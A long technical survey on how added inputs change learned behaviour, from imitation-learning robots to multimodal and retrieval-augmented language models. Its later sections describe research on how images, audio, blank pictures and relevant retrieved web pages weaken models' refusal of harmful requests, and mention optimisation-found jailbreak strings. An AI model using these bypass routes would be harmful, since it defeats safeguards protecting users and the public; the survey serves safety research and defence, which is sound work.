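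Another option is to let the learner practise in a simulator. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the learner earns reward when a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. De Haan and colleagues found that the previous action made no significant difference to this method, although GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. By contrast, Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, found that with the previous action among the inputs, GAIL's average return fell from 3,506 to 579 on Hopper and from 3,847 to 2,052 on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. Their test changed the conditions after training, which may explain the disagreement.

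### Robots that know where their arms are

Robot policies usually receive the robot's own position along with the camera images. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, tested what this input does when an arm has to put a pen into a holder. All the demonstrations took place at a table 80 cm high. The table gives the successes in 30 attempts at that height and at two others, with the same cameras throughout:

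| Position input | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Included, with random noise in training | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Included, shifted by hand to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Left out | 30 | 30 | 17 |

At the original height, these policies were indistinguishable. With the table fixed, the arm's position is enough to predict the next movement, so the policy had little need for the image. Shifting the position reading by hand restored every success, which shows that the position input, not the unfamiliar view, caused the failures. At 90 cm, the shifted reading also worked better than no reading, so the input was still useful when it was consistent with training.

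Leaving out the position input worked only because the policy specified movements relative to the hand. With three other ways of specifying movements, policies without that input never succeeded at a new height.

Removing one misleading input can also make a policy rely on another. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a policy to fly a simulated drone through forests by imitating an expert planner. On recorded flights its velocity commands had a median error of 0.02 m/s, but it failed all 60 test missions. Lee then replaced one input at a time with its value from another moment. Replacing the drone's last command changed the new command by a median of 0.85 m/s, while replacing the image or the goal changed it by 0.01 m/s. A policy trained without the last command copied the measured velocity instead and also failed every mission.

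Lee withheld both inputs from a later policy, which did respond to the image and the goal, but its median error on recorded flights was 0.31 m/s. The first successes came from DAgger, a method in which the learner flies and the expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches. One round raised success to 21% of 180 missions, and further rounds did not improve it. Success rose to 52% when Lee added a safety layer that keeps a record of nearby obstacles and corrects the policy's commands, but the policy itself did not change. The evidence is limited to simulated flights and one training run per method, but the replacement test shows much more directly than the driving results which input was copied.

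### When the extra input is necessary

Sometimes a robot can't do the task without the additional input. If it has to put exactly two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl, it needs to know how many it has already added. *BPP* (Mark, Liang et al., 2026) compared policies with and without memory on four such tasks, using real robots. Policies that received only the current images succeeded in 14.4% of attempts on average, and policies that also received past images succeeded in 12.8%. Past images helped in two tasks, but lowered success from 40% to 25% in the marshmallow task and from 11.1% to zero in a search through drawers.

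Mark and colleagues attribute the problem to how poorly demonstrations cover the possible histories. The number of histories grows exponentially with their length, and skilled operators' demonstrations contain few failed grasps or second attempts. One of their simulated tasks, in which the robot enters a password, supports this explanation. They gave the network extra training to report how many buttons it had pressed, which was the information the task required. Its accuracy rose on the expert's recordings but fell from 86% to 18% on its own runs, and its success rate fell from about 56% to 19%.

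The proposed remedy is to have a vision-language model select a few important past images, such as the moment when the robot dropped something into the bowl, and to keep only those. Average success on the real robots rose to 53.6%. In a mug-swapping task, the policy with the full history did equally well once it had enough demonstrations, so the history itself wasn't the obstacle there.

An added history can also do harm even when its content isn't misleading. *MOON* (2026) studies systems that follow written directions using camera images, and finds that storing past images makes it harder for these systems to recover after leaving the route. Most of the harm remained when the researchers replaced the stored images with copies of the current one or with noise, so a learned correlation with the content of past images can't be the main explanation.

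Similar doubts apply to a recent extension of de Haan and colleagues' repair. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to pass a red cube from one arm to the other while six irrelevant cubes lay on the table. When they removed the irrelevant cubes, the robot's success rate fell from 89% to 23%. Their method, Causal-ACT, applies random masks to the features that a network extracts from the image, then looks for the mask that earns the most reward. With this method, the robot succeeded 82% of the time without the irrelevant cubes.

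The original failure, which Chen and colleagues describe as causal confusion, looks more like the case of the earlier linear classifier, where training can put an arbitrary weight on a constant input. The six cubes never moved or changed colour during training, so they could hardly have helped predict the expert's actions, except perhaps when an arm hid them from the camera.

Causal-ACT can't search all its hypotheses either, because the image has 153,600 features. Varying the number, positions and colours of the cubes in training gave 91% success at the best setting, slightly better than Causal-ACT. But varying the scenes this way requires developers to anticipate what might change, and it did much worse when most of the training scenes had many cubes.

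A new sensor can also reduce causal confusion by measuring a cause of the expert's behaviour that the existing inputs missed. In *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025), a robot that pulled objects out of a cluttered space became gentler when its policy received force measurements. An expert who feels resistance and eases off is responding to a force that a camera may not show, and a policy without force readings has to infer it from other cues.

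### Competition between modalities

An added input can displace an old one even if both are reliable and neither is a consequence of the system's actions. Let the correct output be y = 1 and the score be s = wx + vz, where x is the old input and z is the added one, and suppose training reduces the squared error (y − s)². Each training step changes w in proportion to (y − s)x and v in proportion to (y − s)z, so once the weight on one input has grown enough to remove the error, the weight on the other stops changing too.

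With x = 1 and z = 3, and both weights starting at zero, the weight v on z grows three times as fast as the weight w on x. Training stops at w = 0.1 and v = 0.3, where the new input contributes 0.9 to the score and the old one 0.1. Without z, training would have given x a weight of 1. If the new channel is later empty (z = 0), the score drops from 1 to 0.1, so retraining has weakened the rule in the restricted setting, where it used to hold.

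*The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives a similar account of networks that combine several modalities. The modality that reduces the error fastest dominates the training, and the others receive only weak updates. Researchers call this *modality competition*. In *AIM* (2025), a network trained on sound and video together was about as accurate on sound as one trained on sound alone, but substantially less accurate on video. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) found that about 2 bits of information about the answer came only from sound, and close to zero came only from video.

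The combined system can even perform worse than one of its parts. *SiMO* (2026) reports that an object detector trained on both cameras and LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances, did worse than one trained on LiDAR alone. The paper attributes this to the LiDAR part of the network learning faster and leaving the camera part undertrained. The LiDAR part learns faster because LiDAR gives three-dimensional positions directly, while the network has to work them out from a camera image.

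These experiments trained the modalities together, but when developers extend an existing system, the old channel may have a head start. In the example above, if w is already 1 and v is 0, the error is zero before training begins, so v never changes. The system keeps the old rule and ignores the new channel. Real systems rarely start with no error, so the outcome will usually lie between this case and joint training.

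Several methods try to balance the modalities. *MILES* (2025) adjusts the learning rate of the dominant modality, and *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* trains each modality separately before combining them. According to *AIM*, earlier methods generally improved the weaker modality at the expense of the stronger one. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* cites a theoretical result that the network can use only one modality during an early phase of joint training, leaving a bias that later gradient adjustments can't fully correct.

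*MSCR* (2026) penalises excessive reliance on one modality. It measures reliance by replacing that modality's input with one from another example and checking how much the prediction changes, much as Lee did with the drone. A large change shows that the prediction depends on the modality, but it doesn't show whether that dependence is appropriate.

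## Adding images and audio to a text-trained model

A vision-language model usually starts as a language model that already refuses harmful requests in text. Developers then retrain it to use pictures, but this retraining may have little to do with refusal.

LLaVA-1.5, an open model that several of the studies below use, has three parts. Its *encoder*, a network already trained to match pictures with captions, turns a picture into 576 vectors. The language model, Vicuna-7B, can't use them directly because its input vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, have a different length. A small network called the *projector* converts each image vector to the right length, and the converted vectors go into the language model's input sequence next to those for the words of the request. An audio encoder can supply vectors for sound in the same way.

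Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, set out the two stages of training. The first uses pictures with captions. If H is the encoder's output, f_W the projector with weights W, and P the probability that the language model gives to a text, the loss is

L_pre = −log P(caption | f_W(H)).

The loss is small when the caption is probable given the picture. Only W changes at this stage, while the encoder and the language model stay frozen. The second stage, fine-tuning, adds an instruction, such as a question about the picture, and trains the parts together:

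L_SFT = −log P(answer | instruction, f_W(H)).

The captioning loss is low for any vectors that lead to the right caption, even if they don't resemble the vectors of words. Suppose the projector outputs just two numbers. The first determines the caption, and the second affects only whether the model refuses. The loss doesn't depend on the second number, so training doesn't correct it, just as it never corrected the weight on a constant input in the earlier linear classifier. Refusal training used the values that words produce, and a picture may produce quite different ones, so the model could refuse less often or more often.

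The vectors from the picture are a more likely cause of weakened refusal than changes to the language model from fine-tuning. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which the fine-tuned language model, tested on its own, had lost little of its safety.

### Blank pictures and matched requests

According to *VLM-GUARD* (2025), LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 15% of 100 harmful requests in plain text and to 34% of the same requests with a blank image. The difference is probably not due to chance, though its exact size is uncertain with so few requests. For requests deceptively worded to get past refusals, the rate rose only from 42% to 46% with the blank image.

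Newer models don't always respond this way. In Li and colleagues' tests, a blank image left some models' refusal rates almost unchanged and made Qwen3-VL-2B stricter.

Refusal rates drop more consistently when part of the harmful content is in the image. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 972 pairs of requests, with one version of each in text only and the other combining text with an image. Refusal of the harmful requests fell by about 32 points on average in four open models, by 26 points in GPT-5.4-mini and by 22 in Gemini-3-Flash.

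Misunderstood pictures can explain only a small part of the drop. Zhang, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash compare the two versions of each request, and they classified 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs, respectively, as having the same intent. GPT-5.4-mini also classified the answers that were not refusals. Between 83% and 98% of them, depending on the model tested, addressed the harmful request at least in part.

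### The modality gap

One hypothesis is that image vectors are too far from text vectors for refusal to carry over. Image and text representations often occupy separate regions of their shared space, a separation called the *modality gap*. Yang and colleagues found that in LLaVA, typical distances between image and text vectors were more than 30 times the distances between text vectors.

They measure the gap with the *Modality Integration Rate* (MIR), which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024. At each layer k of the language model, we collect the vectors vₖ at the positions of the image and the vectors tₖ at the positions of the words. We rescale both so that the text vectors have an average length of 1, discard outliers, and measure how far apart the two clouds of points are. Then

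MIR = log Σₖ FID(vₖ, tₖ).

The Fréchet distance (FID) compares the centres and spread of two clouds of points. In one dimension, it is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the means are 3 apart and the standard deviations are 2 and 1, the distance is 3² + 1² = 10. A high Modality Integration Rate (MIR) means, despite the name, that images and text are poorly integrated.

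Yang and colleagues compared MIR with the unsafe rate on 750 harmful requests, each with a related photograph from the web. The correlation was 0.71 when they measured the gap after fine-tuning and 0.78 after pretraining. The two measurements of the gap were correlated at 0.93, so fine-tuning largely preserved the differences between models.

These figures come from very few models. Yang and colleagues mention five but name four, and their list of MIR values has six entries, including one for their own modified model. With five independent models, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and with six it must exceed 0.81. Neither correlation with the unsafe rate reaches these values. The models also aren't independent, since several are versions of LLaVA, and the two versions of each size share a single pretraining value.

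Changing the gap and measuring the result is a better test. During pretraining, Yang and colleagues add a second loss, the average squared distance between every image vector and every word vector of the caption:

L_total = L_pre + α · (1/mn) Σₐ Σ_b ‖vₐ − t_b‖².

Here m and n are the numbers of image and word vectors, and α keeps the new term at about the same size as the captioning loss. This method is called ReGap and is unrelated to the method of the same name by Guo and colleagues.

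The new term does less matching than it may seem to. For any image vector v, the average squared distance to the words equals the squared distance to their mean, t̄, plus a quantity that doesn't depend on v:

(1/n) Σ_b ‖v − t_b‖² = ‖v − t̄‖² + (1/n) Σ_b ‖t_b − t̄‖².

The term therefore pulls all 576 image vectors towards the same point, the average of the caption's word vectors. On its own it would erase the differences between parts of the picture, and only the captioning loss preserves them.

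This pull made the models safer. The average unsafe rate fell from 50.4% to 44.8% in LLaVA and from 39.5% to 30.6% in ShareGPT4V, which has the same design but different training data. It fell from 54.4% to 30.1% in MiniGPT-4, which Yang and colleagues could test on only some of the benchmarks. The pull required no examples of harmful requests. LLaVA's average score on ordinary tasks fell slightly, from 49.6 to 48.5, with one of the larger losses on questions about text inside pictures.

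On average, LLaVA's unsafe rate fell by 11 points on the three tests with a harmful typed request, but by less than 2 points on the four tests where the typed request was neutral and the harm was in the picture. Even after this improvement, its average unsafe rate was 44.8%, far above the 12.4% for Vicuna-7B on text alone.

The gap seems to contribute to the problem, but a smaller gap didn't guarantee a safer model. After fine-tuning, the modified LLaVA had a lower MIR than the unmodified ShareGPT4V (1.85 compared with 2.53), but it gave unsafe answers to more of the harmful requests that included photographs (52.0% compared with 47.2%).

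### Drift away from text

MIR measures the size of the gap but not its direction. A picture could move the activations a long way without affecting refusal, or move them only slightly and affect refusal a lot. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies two directions, using models that accept images, audio and video as well as text.

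At each layer, they compute a refusal direction r from text requests, using the same contrast as Rodríguez and colleagues, between harmful requests that the model refused and those it carried out. For *modality drift*, they take harmful requests in text and the same requests in other formats, and average the difference between the two activations. They then remove the part of this difference that lies along r:

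g = g_raw − [(g_raw · r) / ‖r‖²] r.

Suppose the activations have two coordinates and the refusal direction lies along the first. If harmful requests average (2, 0) as text and (1, 3) as pictures, the raw drift from text to pictures is (−1, 3). Removing the part along the refusal direction leaves g = (0, 3).

Guo and colleagues then ask whether refused and answered requests become harder to tell apart as drift grows. They sort the harmful inputs by their position along g and, within each range, compute the *conditional refusal separability*. For each input, let a be its average distance along r from the other inputs in its own group, refused or answered, and b its average distance from the other group. The score is the average of

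(b − a) / max(a, b).

If the refused inputs are at 4 and 5 along r and the answered inputs are at 0 and 1, the score is about 0.75. If the refused inputs are at 1 and 3 and the answered inputs are at 0 and 2, the score is −0.25.

In all three models that Guo and colleagues examined, separability fell and the unsafe rate rose as drift increased. Image-only requests drifted furthest in MiniCPM-o-4.5, the model whose activations they plotted. The refusal directions they computed for each format were still very similar, especially in the last layer. This suggests that the models had a refusal direction shared across formats but used it less reliably for inputs far from text.

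Drift might only accompany some other cause, so Guo and colleagues subtracted it from the activations at every layer while the model processed the input:

h′ = h − λg.

With λ = 0.2, the example picture's activation moves from (1, 3) to (1, 2.4). Its position along the refusal direction is still 1, so any extra refusal must come from what later layers do with the changed activation. The unsafe rate generally fell as λ rose. In later layers, activations moved towards refusal, much further for harmful inputs than for benign ones.

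This is good evidence that drift contributes to unsafe answers. A subtraction that merely disrupted the model probably wouldn't affect harmful inputs so selectively, and small values of λ sometimes improved ordinary performance. But g comes entirely from harmful requests, so it may include features of how harm looks or sounds as well as of the format. The models' general ability declined at large λ, probably because the subtraction also removed information they needed from the picture or recording.

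Guo and colleagues' ReGap is designed to limit this drawback by varying λ. It first makes a small trial correction and checks how far the activations in a later layer move towards refusal. If they move far enough, it applies a stronger correction, and otherwise a weaker one. The table compares ReGap with the unmodified models and with ShiftDC, a method by Zou and colleagues. All figures are percentages. The first five columns show unsafe rates, and the last two show accuracy on ordinary questions. OmniBench requires a picture and a sound together, and MMAU tests audio.

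| Model and method | Images | Audio | Video | All formats | MM-SafetyBench | OmniBench | MMAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 82.1 | 56.6 | 65.6 | 65.7 | 76.8 | 32.4 | 66.0 |
| with ShiftDC | 53.0 | 1.0 | 44.4 | 33.1 | 46.3 | 28.0 | 3.2 |
| with Guo and colleagues' ReGap | 17.1 | 8.9 | 34.0 | 20.8 | 14.2 | 34.8 | 66.8 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 86.4 | 57.6 | 72.6 | 64.1 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 76.2 |
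| with ShiftDC | 70.7 | 2.2 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 57.6 | 47.6 | 29.2 |
| with Guo and colleagues' ReGap | 30.6 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 27.8 | 65.4 | 49.2 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 83.8 | 20.8 | 74.4 | 54.5 | 58.1 | 48.8 | 77.6 |
| with ShiftDC | 54.1 | 10.4 | 14.0 | 29.2 | 26.9 | 49.2 | 71.2 |
| with Guo and colleagues' ReGap | 48.5 | 8.8 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 36.3 | 49.6 | 76.8 |

The first four columns come from Omni-SafetyBench, which counts only answers that show the model understood the request. Guo and colleagues' method, ReGap, greatly lowers the average unsafe rate across all formats in every model and barely affects accuracy. They also added the refusal direction directly to the activations. This lowered unsafe rates too, but OmniBench accuracy fell to 15.0%, 30.4% and 35.6% in the three models.

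The gains transferred unevenly to MM-SafetyBench, a set of image tests that Guo and colleagues didn't use to choose the method's strength settings. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, the rate fell by only 4.4 points on these tests.

One result doesn't fit the explanation. For audio combined with text in MiniCPM-o-4.5, the listed correction strengths are 0 for inputs that trigger the stronger correction and −0.1 for the rest. The trigger caught 99% of harmful inputs, so the method should have left almost all of them unchanged, yet the unsafe rate reportedly fell from 35.2% to 16.6%. Either the list contains an error or something other than subtracting drift produced the improvement.

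### A shift along the safety axis

Guo and colleagues discard the part of the drift that lies along the refusal direction, which is −1 in the two-coordinate example. Zou and colleagues consider a very similar component the main problem. In their account, a picture moves the activations of a harmful request towards those of safe requests, so the model treats the request as safer than it is. They call this *safety perception distortion*.

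Zou and colleagues compared requests that contained a picture with versions that had a caption instead. They trained linear classifiers to predict from the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B whether a request was safe. Classifiers trained and tested on the text versions were right about 90% of the time in the middle layers. Accuracy dropped to about 60% when the researchers applied these classifiers to the versions with pictures. The classifiers labelled about 95% of the safe requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones.

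Zou and colleagues then measured the cosine similarity between the shift that a picture causes and the direction from unsafe to safe text. It was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered, meaning that the two directions were close, and below 0.2 for those it refused. Blank images also moved activations towards the safe side. But Zou and colleagues had sorted the requests by whether the model answered them, so the comparison doesn't show whether the shift caused the answers.

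ShiftDC tests this by removing the shift. Let x be the activation for the request with the picture, m the difference between x and the activation for the captioned version, and s the direction from unsafe to safe text. The corrected activation is

x̂ = x − [(m · s) / ‖s‖²] s.

If we treat s in the earlier example as the reverse of the refusal direction, ShiftDC moves the picture from (1, 3) to (2, 3). This restores its position along the refusal direction but doesn't change the drift of 3. Guo and colleagues instead reduce the drift and keep the first coordinate at 1.

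ShiftDC lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate from 69.3% to 39.7% when the harmful content appeared as written text in an image, without reducing the model's score on ordinary image questions. There was less to correct when the content appeared in computer-generated pictures, where the unsafe rate before correction was 45.4%, below the 49.2% for text alone. If any picture made harmful requests seem safer to the model, we would expect these pictures to raise the rate too. They may have conveyed the harmful content less clearly, or they may have made the requests seem only slightly safer, too little to affect the rate.

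### Which evidence separates the accounts

A more familiar explanation is that developers have too few examples of harmful images and recordings for safety training. The results of such training do depend on what the examples cover. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on 1,000 image examples lowered its unsafe rate on images from 82.1% to 34.1% but raised it on video from 65.6% to 72.8%.

However, methods that use no harmful pictures should not help if the models never learned to connect harm in pictures with refusal. Yang and colleagues used only captioned pictures, and their models became safer, though mainly when the typed request was harmful. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, studied harm in the picture itself. They computed refusal directions from text alone and amplified each input's existing component along them. In most layers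 of three newer models, this made the models refuse harmful pictures more often than safe ones, so the text directions carried information about pictures. A shortage of examples may still explain why ordinary training leaves that information unused.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also conclude that the refusal mechanism is intact but bypassed. When they pushed activations across a boundary derived from text, the models began to refuse even benign requests. This shows that a model can still refuse when its activations are on the refusal side of the boundary, but not that it can distinguish harmful pictures from safe ones. The tests by D'Incà and colleagues are more informative about this because they compare the two.

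If pictures simply moved all activations by the same amount, a classifier trained on text would fail because its boundary was in the wrong place, but a new classifier trained on pictures would do as well as the original did on text. Zou and colleagues ran this test, and the new classifiers reached only about 65%. In those two models, then, safe and unsafe requests had also become harder to separate, as Guo and colleagues' account predicts, so a correction that only moved the boundary would leave many errors.

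D'Incà and colleagues found something closer to a common shift in Gemma 3, but in the opposite direction. Activations for safe and harmful pictures both lay strongly towards refusal, and steering at one layer made the model reject 96.4% of safe pictures. To correct this, they subtracted the average activation for plain images in random colours. Activations for harmful pictures then lay towards refusal and those for safe pictures towards acceptance.

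Subtracting the same vector from every activation doesn't change the distance between a safe and a harmful picture along the refusal direction. If the safe picture is at 10 and the harmful one at 11, subtracting 10.5 moves them to −0.5 and 0.5, still 1 apart. The method of D'Incà and colleagues strengthens refusal only for positive values, so it now does so only for the harmful picture. The activations already contained the information about harm, but the part common to all pictures made both values positive.

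Zou and colleagues measured how far a picture moves a request from its captioned version, while D'Incà and colleagues measured where pictures lie relative to text that the model accepts or refuses, so the Gemma result doesn't strictly contradict Zou and colleagues' finding. But it means developers can't assume a picture will always make a request look safer. A correction that pushes every picture towards refusal might help LLaVA but would make Gemma 3 reject even more harmless pictures.

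The interventions also show that neither component of the shift is the whole explanation. ShiftDC and Guo and colleagues' subtraction both lower unsafe rates, although ShiftDC changes only the position along the safety axis and the subtraction leaves that position unchanged at the layer where it is applied. Guo and colleagues' ReGap has a lower average unsafe rate than ShiftDC in all three of their models, but ShiftDC does better on MM-SafetyBench in two of them.

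The audio results are harder to use as evidence for either account. ShiftDC reduced Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's unsafe rate on audio to 1.0%, but the model's accuracy on ordinary audio questions fell from 66.0% to 3.2%. Guo and colleagues attribute this to unstable or meaningless output. They had also adapted the method themselves, replacing image captions with written descriptions of the recordings, and this adaptation may have caused the failure.

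## Adding retrieved documents

Images and sounds reach a language model as vectors unlike those it received during refusal training. Retrieved documents are ordinary text, so we might expect them to weaken refusal less.

The *retriever*, the search program in *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), compares the user's question q with a collection of documents and picks the k best matches, d₁ to d_k. A template joins these to the question and to an instruction i, for example to answer only from the documents. The model G receives the combined text and writes its response:

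r = G(i ⊕ d₁ ⊕ … ⊕ d_k ⊕ q),

where ⊕ means that one text follows another. Without retrieval, the response is r = G(i′ ⊕ q), with a different instruction i′. Retrieval therefore usually changes the instruction as well as adding documents, which makes it harder to say what caused a change in behaviour.

There are good reasons to expect a model to keep refusing harmful questions when it is given trusted documents. Its weights stay the same, and it still receives the question word for word. If the documents contain nothing harmful and the model answers only from them, it has nothing harmful to pass on. Most earlier research on retrieval safety therefore dealt with attackers who plant documents in the collection, including documents with hidden instructions.

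### Unsafe answers from safe documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions with and without retrieval. The retriever searched about 20 million paragraphs of English Wikipedia and supplied the five that best matched the words of each question. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged the answers. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% without retrieval to 9.2% with it, and seven of the other ten models also became markedly less safe.

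Harmful paragraphs explain only a small part of the rise. An and colleagues called a set of five paragraphs unsafe if at least one was unsafe, and 94.7% of the sets were safe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of the questions with safe sets and 31.5% of those with unsafe sets. Out of 10,000 questions, that would mean about 748 unsafe answers with safe sets and 167 with unsafe ones. About 82% of the unsafe answers would therefore come from safe sets, even though an unsafe set is about four times as likely to lead to one.

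That 82% mostly reflects how common safe documents are. The comparison with no retrieval is better evidence that safe documents do harm. If they had left the unsafe rate at 0.3%, they would have led to 28 unsafe answers instead of 748, and the overall rate would have been about 2%. The choice of questions can't explain the difference. Without retrieval, Llama-3-8B failed on 0.3% of all questions, so by the bound on failure rates given earlier, it failed on at most 0.3% / 0.947, or 0.32%, of the questions that later came with safe documents.

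A paragraph counted as unsafe only if two models both flagged it, so some paragraphs labelled "safe" may contain useful details. However, a manual check of a sample supported the method.

The researchers read some of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, it drew on an article about why people deny climate change, and how to answer them, to write a speech denying it. In other cases it added information from its training, even though the instruction limited it to the documents. Explicitly allowing it to use its own knowledge made almost no difference to the rate of unsafe answers.

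Three models hardly changed, for different reasons. Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral without its safety alignment, was already very unsafe, and its unsafe rate fell only from 38.5% without retrieval to 36.7% with safe documents. Gemma-7B's rate fell from 3.4% to 2.2%, but it was also poor at using documents, refusing 22% of a set of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs supplied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows that a model can use documents well and still refuse unsafe requests. It answered more of those harmless questions correctly than any other model, yet its unsafe rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% with safe documents.

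Retrieval can also stop an attack from working. The researchers used an optimisation program to find strings of text that made Llama-3-8B comply with requests it normally refused. Most of these strings stopped working when documents were added, so exceptions to a rule may depend on the input channels as much as the rule itself does.

Some of the new answers may be appropriate. An and colleagues assumed that a model should refuse every question in both settings, but they concede that a system built on a collection of statutes might be right to answer legal questions.

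### Four kinds of context

A retriever doesn't let researchers control what the documents contain. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, supplied the documents themselves. They used 346 harmful questions, each with at least a partial answer in some Wikipedia article, and tested five open models under four conditions. The model received no documents, the article with the answer, articles on the same topic without the answer, or random articles on harmless topics. The table shows how often the models answered the harmful questions accurately, in percent:

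| Model | No documents | Answer present | On topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

An answer counted as accurate if it contained at least one specific fact or method from a reference answer. All five models answered accurately far more often when the article contained such facts or methods, so refusal rates measured without documents greatly overstate how often these models refuse when a document contains the answer.

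However, low accuracy doesn't imply refusal, because a model that tries to comply but doesn't know the answer scores no better than one that declines. The models were also told to use only the documents, so a model that followed this instruction had little chance of answering accurately from random articles.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore measured harm separately, by majority vote of three safety classifiers. For every model, harmful answers were most common when the documents contained the answer and least common with random articles. With on-topic articles, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi gave them slightly more often, and Qwen clearly more often. The classifiers often disagreed about individual answers, but the pattern across conditions was broadly the same for each.

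Judged harm was generally lower than accuracy. The classifiers did not flag as harmful some accurate answers that described historical events or included a disclaimer about educational use, and some of these judgments were probably wrong.

Models that were better at using documents for harmless questions tended to be less accurate on harmful ones, with a correlation of −0.70. The researchers had expected the opposite. With only five models this could easily be chance, but it does not support the idea that skill with documents makes a model less safe.

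When given random articles, the models also cited missing information more often as their reason for refusing. Phi-4, for example, declined one question as harmful when it had no documents, but when it had articles about gardening, it replied only that they didn't cover the subject. Such a reply is harmless, but it isn't evidence that the original refusal rule still holds, because the model might answer if a later search found the right article.

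### Is it just the length?

Adding random articles lowered the rate of harmful answers in all five models, which is good evidence that context length is not the sole cause of weaker refusal. Safety training mostly uses short inputs, so a long context might weaken refusal whatever it contains, but if length were the sole cause, random articles should have raised the rate.

The test doesn't rule out a smaller effect of length, because the contexts weren't equally long. In one example printed in full, the random articles total about 8,300 characters and the on-topic ones about 33,900. The article with the answer has about 9,200, close to the random total. If that example is typical, the most and least harmful conditions had contexts of similar length.

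An and colleagues found that a single retrieved paragraph could change a model's behaviour and that more paragraphs tended to make it less safe. But each extra paragraph also matched the harmful question, so their result can't separate the effect of length from the effect of relevance.

### Pages that oppose the request

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, separated these factors more directly. They collected 1,405 web pages for 320 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each page's relevance to the request and its stance, from opposing the request to providing what it asked for. Eight open models then received a request together with the address of a page, which they fetched with a tool. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 for a full refusal to 5 for full compliance. These are the averages:

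| What the model fetched | Mean harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Page on a different subject | 1.72 |
| Relevant page that opposes the request | 2.25 |
| Relevant page that discusses the subject but doesn't provide what was asked | 2.73 |
| Relevant page that provides what was asked | 2.91 |

Surprisingly, pages with safety warnings or counterarguments made the models more compliant than they were with no page (third row). In one case, a model refused a request to write a threat, but wrote the threat after fetching a page on how to respond to such threats.

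The pages on different subjects were also about harmful activities, and some gave instructions, but they didn't raise the average score. The effect therefore depended on whether the page was relevant to the request.

Nawal and colleagues suggest that a relevant page activates what the model already knows about the subject. In the two Qwen models they examined more closely, about 90% of the three-word sequences in the harmful responses didn't appear in the opposing page. They also measured the probability that a response would open with a word typical of refusals, using 50 requests per model for which an opposing page had raised the harm score:

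| Context | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Opposing page | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Same page with the harmful subject's terms replaced | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Unrelated page of the same length | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The last row corrects for the unequal lengths in the previous experiment. An unrelated page of the same length lowered the probability a little, but a relevant one lowered it far more. The difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers selected requests for which the original page had weakened refusal, and almost any change to such a page might have partly restored refusal.

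Shortening the pages helped only partly. In six models, full pages raised the harm score by an average of 0.92 compared with no page, and replacing them with 400-word summaries reduced that increase to 0.58. Supplying only the five passages that best matched the request left the increase at 0.88. Filtering out harmful pages is also an incomplete remedy, because a safety classifier flagged only 39% of the pages that provided what the request asked for and 19% of those that opposed it.

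The effect of opposing pages varied widely between models. The average score rose in seven of the eight, but the increase was statistically reliable in only five. I calculate from the published scores that the increase averaged 0.7 points in the four Qwen models and 0.2 in the other four.

In six commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, opposing pages raised the score by 0.07 to 0.61 points. These figures exclude copyright requests, for which such pages lowered the score by at least 1.75 points in four of the six models. The researchers explain that these pages usually discuss copyright enforcement instead of the requested work. This is plausible, but it means that opposing pages sometimes make a model more cautious.

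### How the page arrives

Nawal and colleagues also varied how the model received a relevant page. In the *inline* condition, the user's message contained the page. In the *tool-fetched* condition, the model received the harmful request and the page's address together, fetched the page and then answered. In the *decoupled* condition, it fetched the page in response to a harmless instruction, and the harmful request came in the next message.

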